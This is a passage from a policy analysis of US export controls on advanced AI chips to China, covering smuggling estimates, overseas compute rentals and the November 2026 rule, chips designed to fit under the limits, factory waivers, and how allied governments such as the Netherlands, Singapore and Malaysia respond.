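| Aperia and Li Ming, Singapore | Singapore, then Malaysia | About 15,600 H100s, worth $390 million | Alleged lies to suppliers about the end user | Charged with fraud in 2025 |
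| Keelung, Taiwan | Taiwan to China | 130 B300 servers, of which 74 allegedly reached China | Alleged illegal export | Nine people indicted in August 2026 |

Smugglers can disguise an illegal export by shipping the chips first to a country where they can lawfully be sent. In one Los Angeles case, the shipments carried labels for Malaysia or Singapore, and the paperwork looked valid when they left the United States because neither destination then required a licence. An American customs officer who opened the crates would have found the goods listed in the documents, which were false only about the final destination.

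The Singapore charges are for lying to server suppliers, not for breaking American export rules. A fraud charge lets a country prosecute without enforcing another government's controls, but it would not cover a trader who told a willing supplier the truth.

American prosecutions for chip smuggling have had mixed results. EconoTimes counted 14 defendants in five cases by December 2026. The cases had produced several guilty pleas and judgments, but also a ruling that excluded key evidence.

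### How many chips got through?

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, measured in 8-bit operations per second. A B200, a newer chip, counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, based on Epoch's figures. The median would be roughly 3% of the world's AI compute, about as much as the American AI company xAI had at the time.

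Epoch estimated the figure in two ways and combined the results. One method starts with chips diverted from the lawful supply chain. Epoch added up the allegations in indictments and news reports, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, almost 90% of them from the Super Micro case and the missing Megaspeed chips. It then lowered the total because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may never have reached China, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling.

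A simplified version shows how much depends on that last adjustment. Suppose that three-quarters of the Super Micro chips reached China, along with half of the missing Megaspeed chips and everything in the smaller cases. That makes about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Take off a fifth for unreliable reports, and 152,000 remain. The total then depends on the share of smuggling that comes to light:

| Share detected | Implied total |
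|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

The simplified sum is close to the median of 530,000 from Epoch's full simulation of this method, which gives a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nobody knows the detection rate. Epoch's median guess of 25% is based on estimates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and its report gives the top of the likely range as 80% in one place and 60% in another. The detection rate was also unknown when authorities seized seven VAX computers in 1983, though investigating a repeat smuggler can reveal earlier shipments that nobody intercepted.

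The other method starts from the black market in China. Journalists found dozens of vendors in 2024, and Epoch multiplied a likely number of vendors by a likely volume for each. If 75 vendors each sold 1,600 chips in a year, the total would be 120,000. Epoch also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, which would raise the total in this example to about 146,000. The method gives a median estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents for the whole period, with an even wider range.

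The two methods roughly agree, which is encouraging, but they aren't fully independent. Both use press reports, and some of the chips on sale in China probably also appear in the indictments. The December charges also connect the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases, which Epoch counted separately in April, so those cases may overlap.

Trade statistics offer a partial check on smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, since selling restricted chips is legal inside China and a smuggler may therefore have to lie when the servers leave Malaysia but not when they arrive. The gap could also have innocent causes. China generally records where imported goods were made, so it would count a server assembled in Malaysia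 and bought through Hong Kong as Malaysian, whereas Malaysia might record it as an export to Hong Kong.

### Why the estimates differ

CNAS (2025), the Center for a New American Security in Washington, estimated that smuggled chips provided between 1% and 40% of China's AI training compute, with a median of 10%. That looks far below Epoch's third. Epoch's comparison of the main estimates shows that the gap is smaller for the same year:

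| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000–1.3 million |
| CNAS and ChinaTalk combined | 2024–25 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
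| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

(Medians of uncertain quantities do not add up exactly, which is why the totals differ slightly from the sums of the two years.)

Most of the difference comes from 2025, which CNAS did not cover. In Epoch's estimate, smugglers moved three times as much computing power that year as in 2024. They moved more chips, and about half were newer models such as the B200. Epoch also assumed a more powerful mix of chips than CNAS did for 2024 and than ChinaTalk did for 2025. The percentages also measure different things, because CNAS compared smuggled chips with China's training compute and Epoch compared them with all of China's AI compute.

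CNAS based part of its estimate on 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Server listings with stock figures offered about 1,200 chips each on average, and card listings about 400, which together implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS considered these data patchy and probably unreliable. Several brokers may advertise the same servers, and a broker may advertise servers he doesn't have yet but hopes to find once someone orders them.

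Epoch's range implies that smuggled chips made up about 19% to 57% of China's AI compute. All these estimates leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Nvidia has disputed the importance of smuggling more than the figures. In May 2025 Huang said that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion, a claim that is hard to maintain after Sun's guilty plea. The company has also argued that smuggled chips make poor data centres, because it services and supports only authorised products. The lack of support is a real disadvantage for buyers, as it was for Soviet factories with smuggled machines, but Chinese companies have evidently found the chips worth buying at well above the normal price.

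### Who gains from a smuggled server?

Epoch estimates that black-market prices are 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charged. One broker in its list sold $180 million of chips for $230 million, a mark-up of only 28%, while another roughly doubled his money on $50 million of chips. *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, a Financial Times investigation from July 2025, found sellers advertising openly on Chinese social media, and one distributor said there was "no shortage".

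The mark-up goes to the middlemen. When a server maker sells to a front company, both it and the chip designer receive their ordinary prices. The break-even probability from the Toshiba case, profit divided by penalty, is therefore very different for the middlemen than for these two companies.

For a recent penalty, take Seagate, an American maker of disk drives. In 2023 it agreed to pay $300 million for selling the Chinese company Huawei about $1.1 billion of drives without licences. That is about 27% of the value of the sales. The maximum civil penalty is much higher, at twice the value of the sale. On $10 million of servers, the two penalties would be $2.7 million and $20 million:

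| Seller | Assumed profit on $10 million of servers | Break-even probability at Seagate's rate | Break-even probability at the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker with a 50% mark-up | $5 million | Sale pays even if detection is certain | 25% |
| Server maker with a 10% margin | $1 million | 37% | 5% |
| Chip designer with a 70% margin on $8 million of chips | $5.6 million | Sale pays even if detection is certain | 28% |

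Prison matters more to brokers than fines do. *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Shao faces three charges with a combined maximum of 30 years in prison. The United States can imprison him only if it can arrest him, and he would risk little inside China, where reselling the chips is legal. Sun was in California when the FBI came for him. Brokers who stay out of reach can recruit others to take the risk, and a 50% mark-up leaves plenty of money to pay them.

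The server maker has the weakest motive. Super Micro would have earned perhaps $250 million on Company-1's orders, at an assumed margin of 10%, but risked a penalty of up to $5 billion. Its compliance holds suggest that at least part of the company saw the danger. A sales executive's incentives are different, as they were for Toshiba Machine's managers, because he gets credit for large orders while the company bears most of the risk. Liaw allegedly wrote of catching "the early market share" in the text that urged Shao to order 256 servers.

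The table overstates what a chip designer gains from smuggling. In 2024 and 2025 Nvidia could sell almost every advanced chip it could get made, so a lawful customer would usually have bought the chips that went to smugglers. The illicit sales therefore added almost nothing to Nvidia's profit. They would add much more if supply caught up with demand and Nvidia needed buyers like Megaspeed to keep its sales growing.

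Nvidia also faces little legal risk as long as it does not know where its chips end up. A company that sells to a lawful buyer in Singapore has broken no rule if the buyer later deceives it. American law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but prosecutors would have to prove that the ignorance was deliberate. A company that investigates its customers thoroughly, meanwhile, may learn things that oblige it to stop selling. Seagate was easier to punish because it sold drives to Huawei directly. If the drives had first passed through three distributors, BIS would have had to show what Seagate knew about each of them.

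Tighter controls can make smuggling more attractive. After the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, smugglers sold over $1 billion of Nvidia chips in China within about three months, according to the Financial Times. When Washington reversed the restriction in July, black-market demand seemed to fall. Legal sales of good chips lower the price smugglers can charge, but they also give China compute that the controls were meant to deny.

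## How can barred companies use advanced chips legally?

Chinese companies can rent advanced chips located in other countries. They probably got more computing power this way than by smuggling chips, and until November 2026 American law allowed it in almost any quantity. The United States now requires a licence for large rentals, but a data centre can still supply the computing power of about 760 H100s without one. Two older exceptions let Nvidia sell China chips designed to fall just under American limits and three foreign companies import restricted tools for their factories in China.

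### Why renting was not an export

Export controls did not cover rented chips because the chips stay where they are. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity over a network fell outside its rules, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It treated software on an American server the same way, so foreigners could use it over the internet as long as they could not download it.

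Even a company on the Entity List could therefore rent chips it could not buy. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* gives the early example of iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company that accessed Nvidia's A100 chips through cloud providers.

BIS could have restricted rentals abroad sooner by attaching conditions to chip exports, but Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, notes that it had not used this power. Restraint had some benefits, since American cloud companies kept Chinese customers and American intelligence agencies could legally collect information from those companies about foreigners abroad. The threat of cutting off access also gave Washington leverage, though it could carry out that threat only once.

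The intelligence argument is weakest for data centres outside the United States, where Chinese companies seem to do most of their renting. Tan thinks they prefer these data centres because Washington can learn less there. American officials were already worried about such access in 2024. According to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, the officials made the Emirati AI company G42 sell its stakes in Chinese firms, including TikTok's owner ByteDance, to keep its supply of Nvidia chips.

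### How much did Chinese companies rent?

Journalists have found several large deals. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, also Blackwell chips. According to Engadget's *ByteDance will reportedly buy NVIDIA's latest AI chips*, ByteDance arranged to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud, with the hardware costing over $2.5 billion.

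ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the most detailed estimate of the total, with a median of 1.03 million H100-equivalents and a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It combines the likely sizes of known clusters, most importantly one that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, with allowances for American, European and other Asian data centres. It then scales up the result to account for undiscovered rentals.

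| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents, median |
|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 |

On these figures, renting adds 56% to the compute that Chinese companies have in China. The rented amount also exceeds Epoch AI's higher median estimate for smuggling, 660,000. Chinese companies owned about 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. ChinaTalk's figure for rentals would add roughly another 5%.

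The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The INF Tech, Tencent and ByteDance deals total about 133,000 H100-equivalents, or an eighth of the median, so most of the estimate depends on guesses about other clusters. The four largest American cloud companies would not tell ChinaTalk how much of their compute serves Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The top figure would be close to half of the 20 million that the leading chip designers had sold, so it is better read as an upper limit than a likely value.

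Distance is unlikely to stop Chinese companies from using the rented chips for large training runs. During training, chips mainly exchange data with other chips in the same building, so the customer can be thousands of miles away. ChinaTalk doubts that such runs are feasible because of delays in sending data over long distances, but Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained their latest models in Southeast Asian data centres. Chinese rules on sending personal data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle than distance.

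### The rule of 19 November 2026

The rule requires a licence for knowingly supplying an overseas data centre that rents "significant" compute to companies from China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of a chip's power. The rule also covers subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is from one of these countries, so Tencent cannot avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS decides applications case by case, so it can still approve a rental.

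Suppose a Japanese data centre orders 5,000 B200s and intends to rent most of them to Tencent. The server maker needs a licence if it knows this, but not if the data centre says its customers are Japanese and reasonable checks reveal nothing suspicious. If the data centre later rents the chips to Tencent, it must get a licence itself. According to Morrison Foerster, this duty applies even to an owner who took no part in the original sale. The control also applies to chips inside a foreign-made server, however small the American share of the server's value.

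Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or stop. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". BIS can't take back chips that are already in Malaysia, so it threatens to restrict the owner's future purchases. A data centre that plans to expand therefore has more reason to comply than one that already has all the chips it needs.

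The legality of past rentals is not fully settled. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres "significant but contestable".

The rule probably still doesn't cover renting chips inside the United States, because BIS wrote it for overseas data centres and selling chips to an American company at home is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in early 2026, would extend BIS's authority to rentals both in the United States and overseas. Tan warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to turn to American ones. The closer American surveillance they would face there may deter some of them.

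### What the threshold allows

TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, and the threshold of 12 million equals roughly 760 H100s. A B200 has a TPP of about 39,500, so the threshold equals about 300 B200s.

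The 760 H100s in a data centre just below the threshold would cost about $24 million, at $31,000 each. If each performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's in about four months. A run a hundred times larger, closer to the biggest of 2025, would take over 30 years. One such data centre is enough to train a model that was impressive in early 2025, but not one of the leading models.

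The limit applies to each data centre or group of "linked" ones, meaning sites that operate as one by sharing resources, balancing work and copying data between them. A customer that rents 760 H100s at each of ten unlinked sites gets 7,600 chips, with a combined TPP of 120 million, without crossing the threshold at any of them. The table shows how many sites the reported deals would need if each site held as many chips as it could without a licence, counting INF Tech's chips as B200s.

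| Customer | Chips | Combined TPP | Unlinked sites needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | 2,300 | 91 million | 8 |
| Tencent | 15,000 | 593 million | 50 |
| ByteDance | 36,000 | 1,422 million | 119 |

INF Tech could plausibly find eight sites, but ByteDance would have trouble finding 119 sites, and running them would cost far more than running one large cluster. The threshold is therefore a real obstacle to the largest customers, although a small company could get around it.

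A company that wants to answer users' questions or run many small experiments can divide the work among sites that never communicate. Training one large model, however, would require the sites to exchange results constantly, which could make them count as linked. It is less clear whether data centres count as linked if the customer connects them itself and they belong to different operators who don't know about each other.

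BIS's introduction to the rule leaves unclear whether the threshold counts each Chinese customer separately or all of them together, because it refers in one place to "an entity" and in another to "companies". If the threshold counts them separately, ten unrelated Chinese companies could each rent 760 H100s in the same building. Morrison Foerster advises its readers to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites before the comment period closes on 19 January 2027. It also suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

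Tang and Tran explain that to catch a customer who splits its work, cloud companies would have to compare payment details, identities and the timing of use across many accounts, and sometimes across intermediaries. Most of the users they watched would be lawful, such as researchers and start-ups. A shell company can make the comparison harder by hiding who owns an account.

### Exemptions for recommendations and American companies

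The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security as other uses. The obvious beneficiaries are Chinese companies with large online shops or social networks, such as Alibaba and ByteDance, and the data centres that serve them.

The chips that recommend videos can also train language models. If ByteDance rented 20,000 B200s for recommendations and used a quarter of them for the forbidden purpose, those 5,000 chips would be more than 16 times the threshold. The data centre's operator would then need a licence, but might not notice the change in use. According to Tan, cloud companies generally say they don't monitor what customers run, although they are technically able to. The exemption therefore depends on a customer's promise about use, as CoCom's end-use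 statements did. As one remedy, Tan mentions restricting rentals by type of chip, so that ordinary commercial work can continue on less powerful ones.

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these five countries unusually high. It exempts buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States. These buyers must file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

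American cloud companies benefit most. They are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and can keep importing chips while local competitors wait for licences. There is a reasonable security argument for treating them differently, since American courts can punish them and they have large businesses to protect. They still need a licence to rent significant compute to Chinese customers.

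But the Super Micro and Tampa cases suggest that an American headquarters does not always prevent diversion. Megaspeed's history suggests that a headquarters test can also encourage front companies.

### Chips designed to fit under a limit

The American export limits of October 2022 covered chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but roughly the same computing power as the A100 and H100. According to The Republic of Agora (2025), BIS later concluded that these chips provided "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

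Any performance limit leaves some chips just below it. The government had good reason not to set the limit too low, since ordinary computers and games machines also need fast chips, but it chose the wrong measure. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that BIS placed too much weight on connection speed. Manufacturers could understate this speed or sell chips that let buyers change it later. BIS also underestimated how much a company could do with large numbers of weaker chips.

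BIS closed this gap in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which replaced the connection test with TPP and a measure of computing power per unit of chip area. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year between the two rules, with the combined computing power of 155,000 H100s.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15% of the H200's computing power, which makes its TPP about 2,370. The main limit was 4,800, but exporters also had to notify the government about chips in a range below it, which Rhodium Group's *All In* calls a grey zone. For a large chip like the H20, that zone began at 2,400, just above the H20's TPP.

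TPP does not measure how fast a chip moves data to and from its memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 very fast memory. Memory speed matters most when a company runs a finished model for users, because the chip has to read the model's weights over and over. ChinaTalk calls the H20 arguably better than the H100 at this work. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025. They count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but that figure understates their value for running models.

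Together, the A800, H800 and H20 account for about 82% of the compute that ChinaTalk estimates China bought legally from foreign companies. The sales benefited Nvidia and gave Chinese developers chips they could install in China with the manufacturer's support. Designing these chips was risky for Nvidia because, as Rhodium Group pointed out in 2023, BIS could change the limits after seeing how companies worked around them. Nvidia still sold a great many chips before the US government restricted them, with about a year to sell the A800 and H800 and about a year and a half to sell the H20.

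The 2026 rule covers only chips that meet the limits for advanced computing, so a data centre with only weaker chips would seem not to reach the rental threshold, however many it had.

### Waivers for factories in China

Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China, and TSMC makes processors in Nanjing. The October 2022 controls on chipmaking tools would have stopped these factories from replacing or upgrading much of their equipment. The US government gave the three companies temporary permission to keep importing the tools, then open-ended permission, which spared them separate applications. In 2025 it withdrew the open-ended permissions, effective at the end of the year. It said it would let companies run their existing factories but not expand or upgrade them, and then granted yearly licences for 2026.

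The main reason was to avoid damage to allies. The two Korean companies make a large share of their memory chips in China, and customers around the world would have faced shortages if the factories had closed. South Korea and Taiwan would also have had less reason to cooperate with the controls. The companies and the firms that sell them tools both benefit.

The waivers let foreign-owned factories in China bring in controlled machines, which local engineers learn to operate and maintain. The factories can also sell their output to Chinese customers. If the Chinese government ever seized a factory, it could use the machines, though it would need foreign parts and technicians to keep them running. For AI compute, the waivers are probably a smaller leak than renting, because TSMC's Nanjing plant uses processes several generations older than the one that makes the H100, and the foreign owners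 have strong reasons to keep their methods from Chinese competitors.

In December 2024 the United States extended its controls on foreign-made chipmaking equipment but exempted countries, such as Japan and the Netherlands, that adopted similar controls, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. This benefited ASML and Tokyo Electron, which could deal with their own governments instead of Washington. What reaches China under the exemption depends on what Dutch and Japanese officials license.

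### Do tighter rules help Chinese suppliers?

Nvidia argues that broad access to American compute ties foreign developers to American technology. It says that if the United States makes its chips harder to buy or rent, customers will turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, which can spend the extra revenue on developing better chips. Tan adds that checking customers costs data centres money, so foreign-owned ones may prefer Chinese chips that involve less paperwork. Southeast Asia's market for data-centre space may grow 42% faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years, and its operators' choices could influence technical standards across the region.

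For the next year or two, this effect is limited because Chinese companies are short of AI chips to export. ChinaTalk estimated that all the AI chips they had made provided less computing power than Chinese customers were renting abroad. A Malaysian operator that wanted to replace Nvidia with Huawei would be competing for chips with Chinese developers who had just lost access to rented ones. The argument becomes stronger later if Chinese factories make many more AI chips.

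The argument is also stronger for Malaysian or Brazilian customers than for Chinese ones. The Chinese government pushes its companies to use Chinese chips regardless of US policy. Tang and Tran cite reports that it approved some imports only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips, and they see no sign that renewed H200 sales have weakened this policy. Data centre operators in Malaysia face no such pressure and can choose the supplier that causes them the least trouble.

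Chinese companies that can no longer rent advanced chips may also turn to smugglers. Tang and Tran warn that tighter rules on cloud access could increase demand for physical chips, including diverted ones. To replace a tenth of the compute that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent, smugglers would have to bring in about 100,000 more H100-equivalents, or about a fifth of what Epoch AI estimates they smuggled in 2025.

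## Do the countries that make and host AI chips agree on what to control?

The countries agree on only some controls. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan all require licences for the most advanced chipmaking tools, but they differ over how strictly to treat China. Singapore and Malaysia, where companies trade and install many AI chips, cooperate with American inquiries, but Malaysia refuses to shut out Chinese investors. Since April 2025, the United States has also repeatedly changed its policy on which chips Nvidia may sell to China.

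### What each government can control

A government can restrict exports by listing an item, naming a buyer, forbidding a use, or forbidding its citizens and companies to provide services such as repairs. The United States does all of these to China's chip industry. In March 2025, CSIS found that the main US allies in chipmaking could all list items on their own authority, but that their other powers were much narrower. The table shows each country's powers at that time.

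| Country | Chip-related items it controlled beyond the international lists | Buyers it could name | Main agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AI chips, fast memory, chipmaking tools | Any it considers a security concern, including Huawei | BIS |
| Netherlands | Lithography machines and other advanced tools | None, except through EU sanctions | Central Import and Export Office |
| Japan | 23 types of chipmaking tool, with 21 more items planned | Mainly those linked to weapons of mass destruction | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry |
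| South Korea | None | Those under UN sanctions | Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy |
| Taiwan | 12 categories of chipmaking equipment, for buyers in China | Those on its own entity list | International Trade Administration |

Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its entity list in June 2025. Dutch exporters now also need licences for the advanced chips and mask-inspection equipment that the EU has added to its common list.

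Until August 2024, South Korean law allowed controls only on goods that an international regime had listed by consensus, so Russia's veto in Wassenaar limited South Korea too. An amendment then let South Korea control items that smaller groups of countries had agreed to control. By March 2025 it had not used this power on advanced chip technology. Its companies had a lot of business in China to lose. Samsung and SK Hynix had invested more than $20 billion in Chinese factories in 2020 and 2021, and about 60% of South Korea's chip exports went to customers in China in 2022, including foreign companies that assemble products there.

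Germany's position is also mostly a choice. American officials asked Germany to stop Carl Zeiss from shipping optical parts for advanced chipmaking to China, but it was reluctant. German officials told CSIS that they could single out a country only through sanctions. But in July 2024 Germany put other chipmaking equipment on its national list, so it could presumably have listed the optics for all destinations and then refused Chinese orders.

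The Netherlands faces a similar legal limit. It cannot blacklist Huawei without EU sanctions, which need every member government's consent. It can still refuse a licence whenever ASML wants to sell Huawei a listed machine, so its inability to blacklist the company matters mainly for unlisted goods.

Governments with similar export control lists can still decide licence applications differently. In 2025 the United States generally presumed it would refuse licences for controlled chips going to China, whereas Japan's 2023 controls reportedly carried no such presumption. EU law can make a government require a licence, but the government may still approve every application.

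The controls also depend on people to check shipments. Japan's trade ministry has an office that inspects exporters, and Taiwan's trade administration shares enforcement with other ministries. The EU does not investigate or prosecute violations itself, so the staff of 27 national governments must enforce its common list. Controls can fail even with an agency in charge. Despite Taiwanese and American controls, TSMC made chips for Sophgo, a Chinese design company that passed them to Huawei.

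### The dispute over chipmaking tools

The Netherlands stopped ASML from selling China its most advanced machines years before the United States imposed its wider controls. In 2019 American officials reportedly persuaded Dutch leaders by showing them classified reports on the danger. In 2020 the Dutch defence ministry concluded that further exports of advanced chip technology would raise the chance that a NATO country would one day have to defend itself against advanced weapons.

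In October 2022 the United States restricted its own companies' tools and then negotiated with its allies. The Netherlands and Japan announced similar controls in March 2023. Japan's took effect in July and the Dutch ones in September, about nine and eleven months after the American controls.

Chinese companies had several months' warning from the March announcements and used the time to stockpile. According to a Financial Times analysis cited by CSIS, China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan. The $2.1 billion increase is only a rough measure of the leak, because the totals include tools that nobody planned to control.

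The allied controls were also narrower. Kevin Wolf told a Senate committee in February 2023 that Dutch and Japanese companies would be able to sell China goods and services that their American competitors could not. Despite the controls, China bought about half of the chipmaking equipment that Japan sold in the first three quarters of 2024. The Netherlands extended its controls to some older lithography machines in September 2024, and both countries announced more controls in January 2025.

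The United States has meanwhile claimed more power over foreign companies. Its December 2024 rule covers foreign-made chipmaking tools that contain any American-origin chip. Chips made with American machines count as American-origin, so CSIS concludes that the definition covers effectively every chip. The Netherlands and Japan were exempt because they had similar controls. South Korea was not exempt, so its companies needed American permission to sell high-bandwidth memory and some chipmaking tools to China.

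One practical argument for controlling foreign production is that firms can otherwise move production to places the controls don't cover. In 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for certain chemicals going to South Korea. Japanese firms moved production to subsidiaries in South Korea, where Japan's controls did not apply.

Much of the current dispute is about machines that Chinese factories already have. These machines need repairs, software updates and trained operators, so a ban on servicing can reduce their value. The Dutch government reportedly declined to renew a licence that let ASML service its machines in China. In 2025 the Trump administration also asked the Netherlands and Japan to stop staff of ASML and Tokyo Electron from maintaining machines there, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*. The US Congress is considering a law to stop ASML's servicing work in China, so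 the company evidently still does some of it.

The proposed law is the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. According to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026), it would cover immersion lithography machines, which are one step below ASML's extreme ultraviolet models, and support for immersion machines already in China. Allied governments would have 150 days to match the American controls. If they did not, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies' tools. Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). China probably accounts for about a fifth of the company's revenue in 2026, according to Faisal's *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (2026).

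The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", and the EU's trade commissioner also objected. The Dutch foreign minister said in Beijing that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls. These statements come from *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) in People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet with an interest in publicising disputes among allies, but Faisal reports similar criticism from Jetten. The Netherlands already controls exports of many of ASML's machines, so it mainly disagrees with the US about how far the controls should go and who should decide.

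The MATCH Act may become law soon. In July 2026 American lawmakers moved to put three export control measures, apparently including the act, into the annual defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for adding the chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so measures that stay in the final text have a good chance of becoming law.

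### Singapore and Malaysia

*S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that in 2025 Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's chip revenue but only 1% of the chips in use. The government says that most of the other chips never enter the country, because companies buy them through Singapore and ship them directly elsewhere. The gap therefore doesn't measure smuggling. Cargo inspections in Singapore would miss most of the trade, so investigators would have to rely on company records.

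Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in November 2026, "We do not enforce America's export controls" (*S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*, Wong Pei Ting, 2026). He added that Singapore did not want companies to use the country to get around those controls. Its police therefore look for offences under Singapore's own laws, such as the alleged fraud against server suppliers that led to charges in 2025.

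The Megaspeed investigation shows how limited this approach can be. Singapore's police and customs began investigating Megaspeed and other companies in February 2025, and American officials inspected Megaspeed's goods and documents that June. The police looked into whether Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, had made false declarations when buying servers. They found too little evidence to charge her over the purchases. They did give her a stern warning for knowingly giving them inaccurate information, and barred her from returning to Singapore. The prime minister said Singapore had asked the United States for information, but "not all of it was forthcoming".

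Malaysia has more at stake because it hosts many of the data centres. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysia also wants American companies to help develop its semiconductor industry.

Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export or tranship American AI chips. That rule is hard to enforce if officials don't know which companies have the chips. In December 2026 the trade minister told parliament that "we don't even know who are importing these chips" and that Malaysia had asked Washington for a list (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). With that list, officials could check whether the chips were still in the country.

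Singapore and Malaysia responded to the November 2026 American rule by offering to cooperate while protecting their access to chips. Singapore sought "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). Malaysia told data centres to comply and ordered the operators of 117 approved projects not to do business with Megaspeed and six related firms. It also began to review past shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). It asked the United States to clarify how the licences would work and what the rule meant for data centres that serve outside customers (The Star, 2026, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*).

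Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, set a limit on this cooperation. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he accepted a condition that American companies may export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. But he rejected any condition that would stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets.

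As BIS describes it, the November rule covers chips sent to Malaysia and computing power rented from data centres, and does not include this condition. Anwar may have been referring to a separate trade deal, since he mentioned "the existing agreements". His statement is therefore weak evidence that Malaysia accepts the new rule, but he did make clear that he will not exclude Chinese investors.

A host country earns money from a data centre whether its customers are American or Chinese, while the security risk that worries the US government falls mainly on others. Malaysia loses little by cutting off seven blacklisted firms but could lose a lot by turning away Chinese investors. The United States is trying to deter countries from tolerating evasion, and Stan reports that those that do could face import restrictions and new licence requirements.

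### American reversals on chip sales

The United States has changed its controls for commercial and diplomatic reasons too. In April 2025 it restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. That summer it reversed the decision, reportedly in return for Chinese concessions on critical minerals, and President Trump said Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. In January 2026 it also began to license the H200, which is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20, for sale to China.

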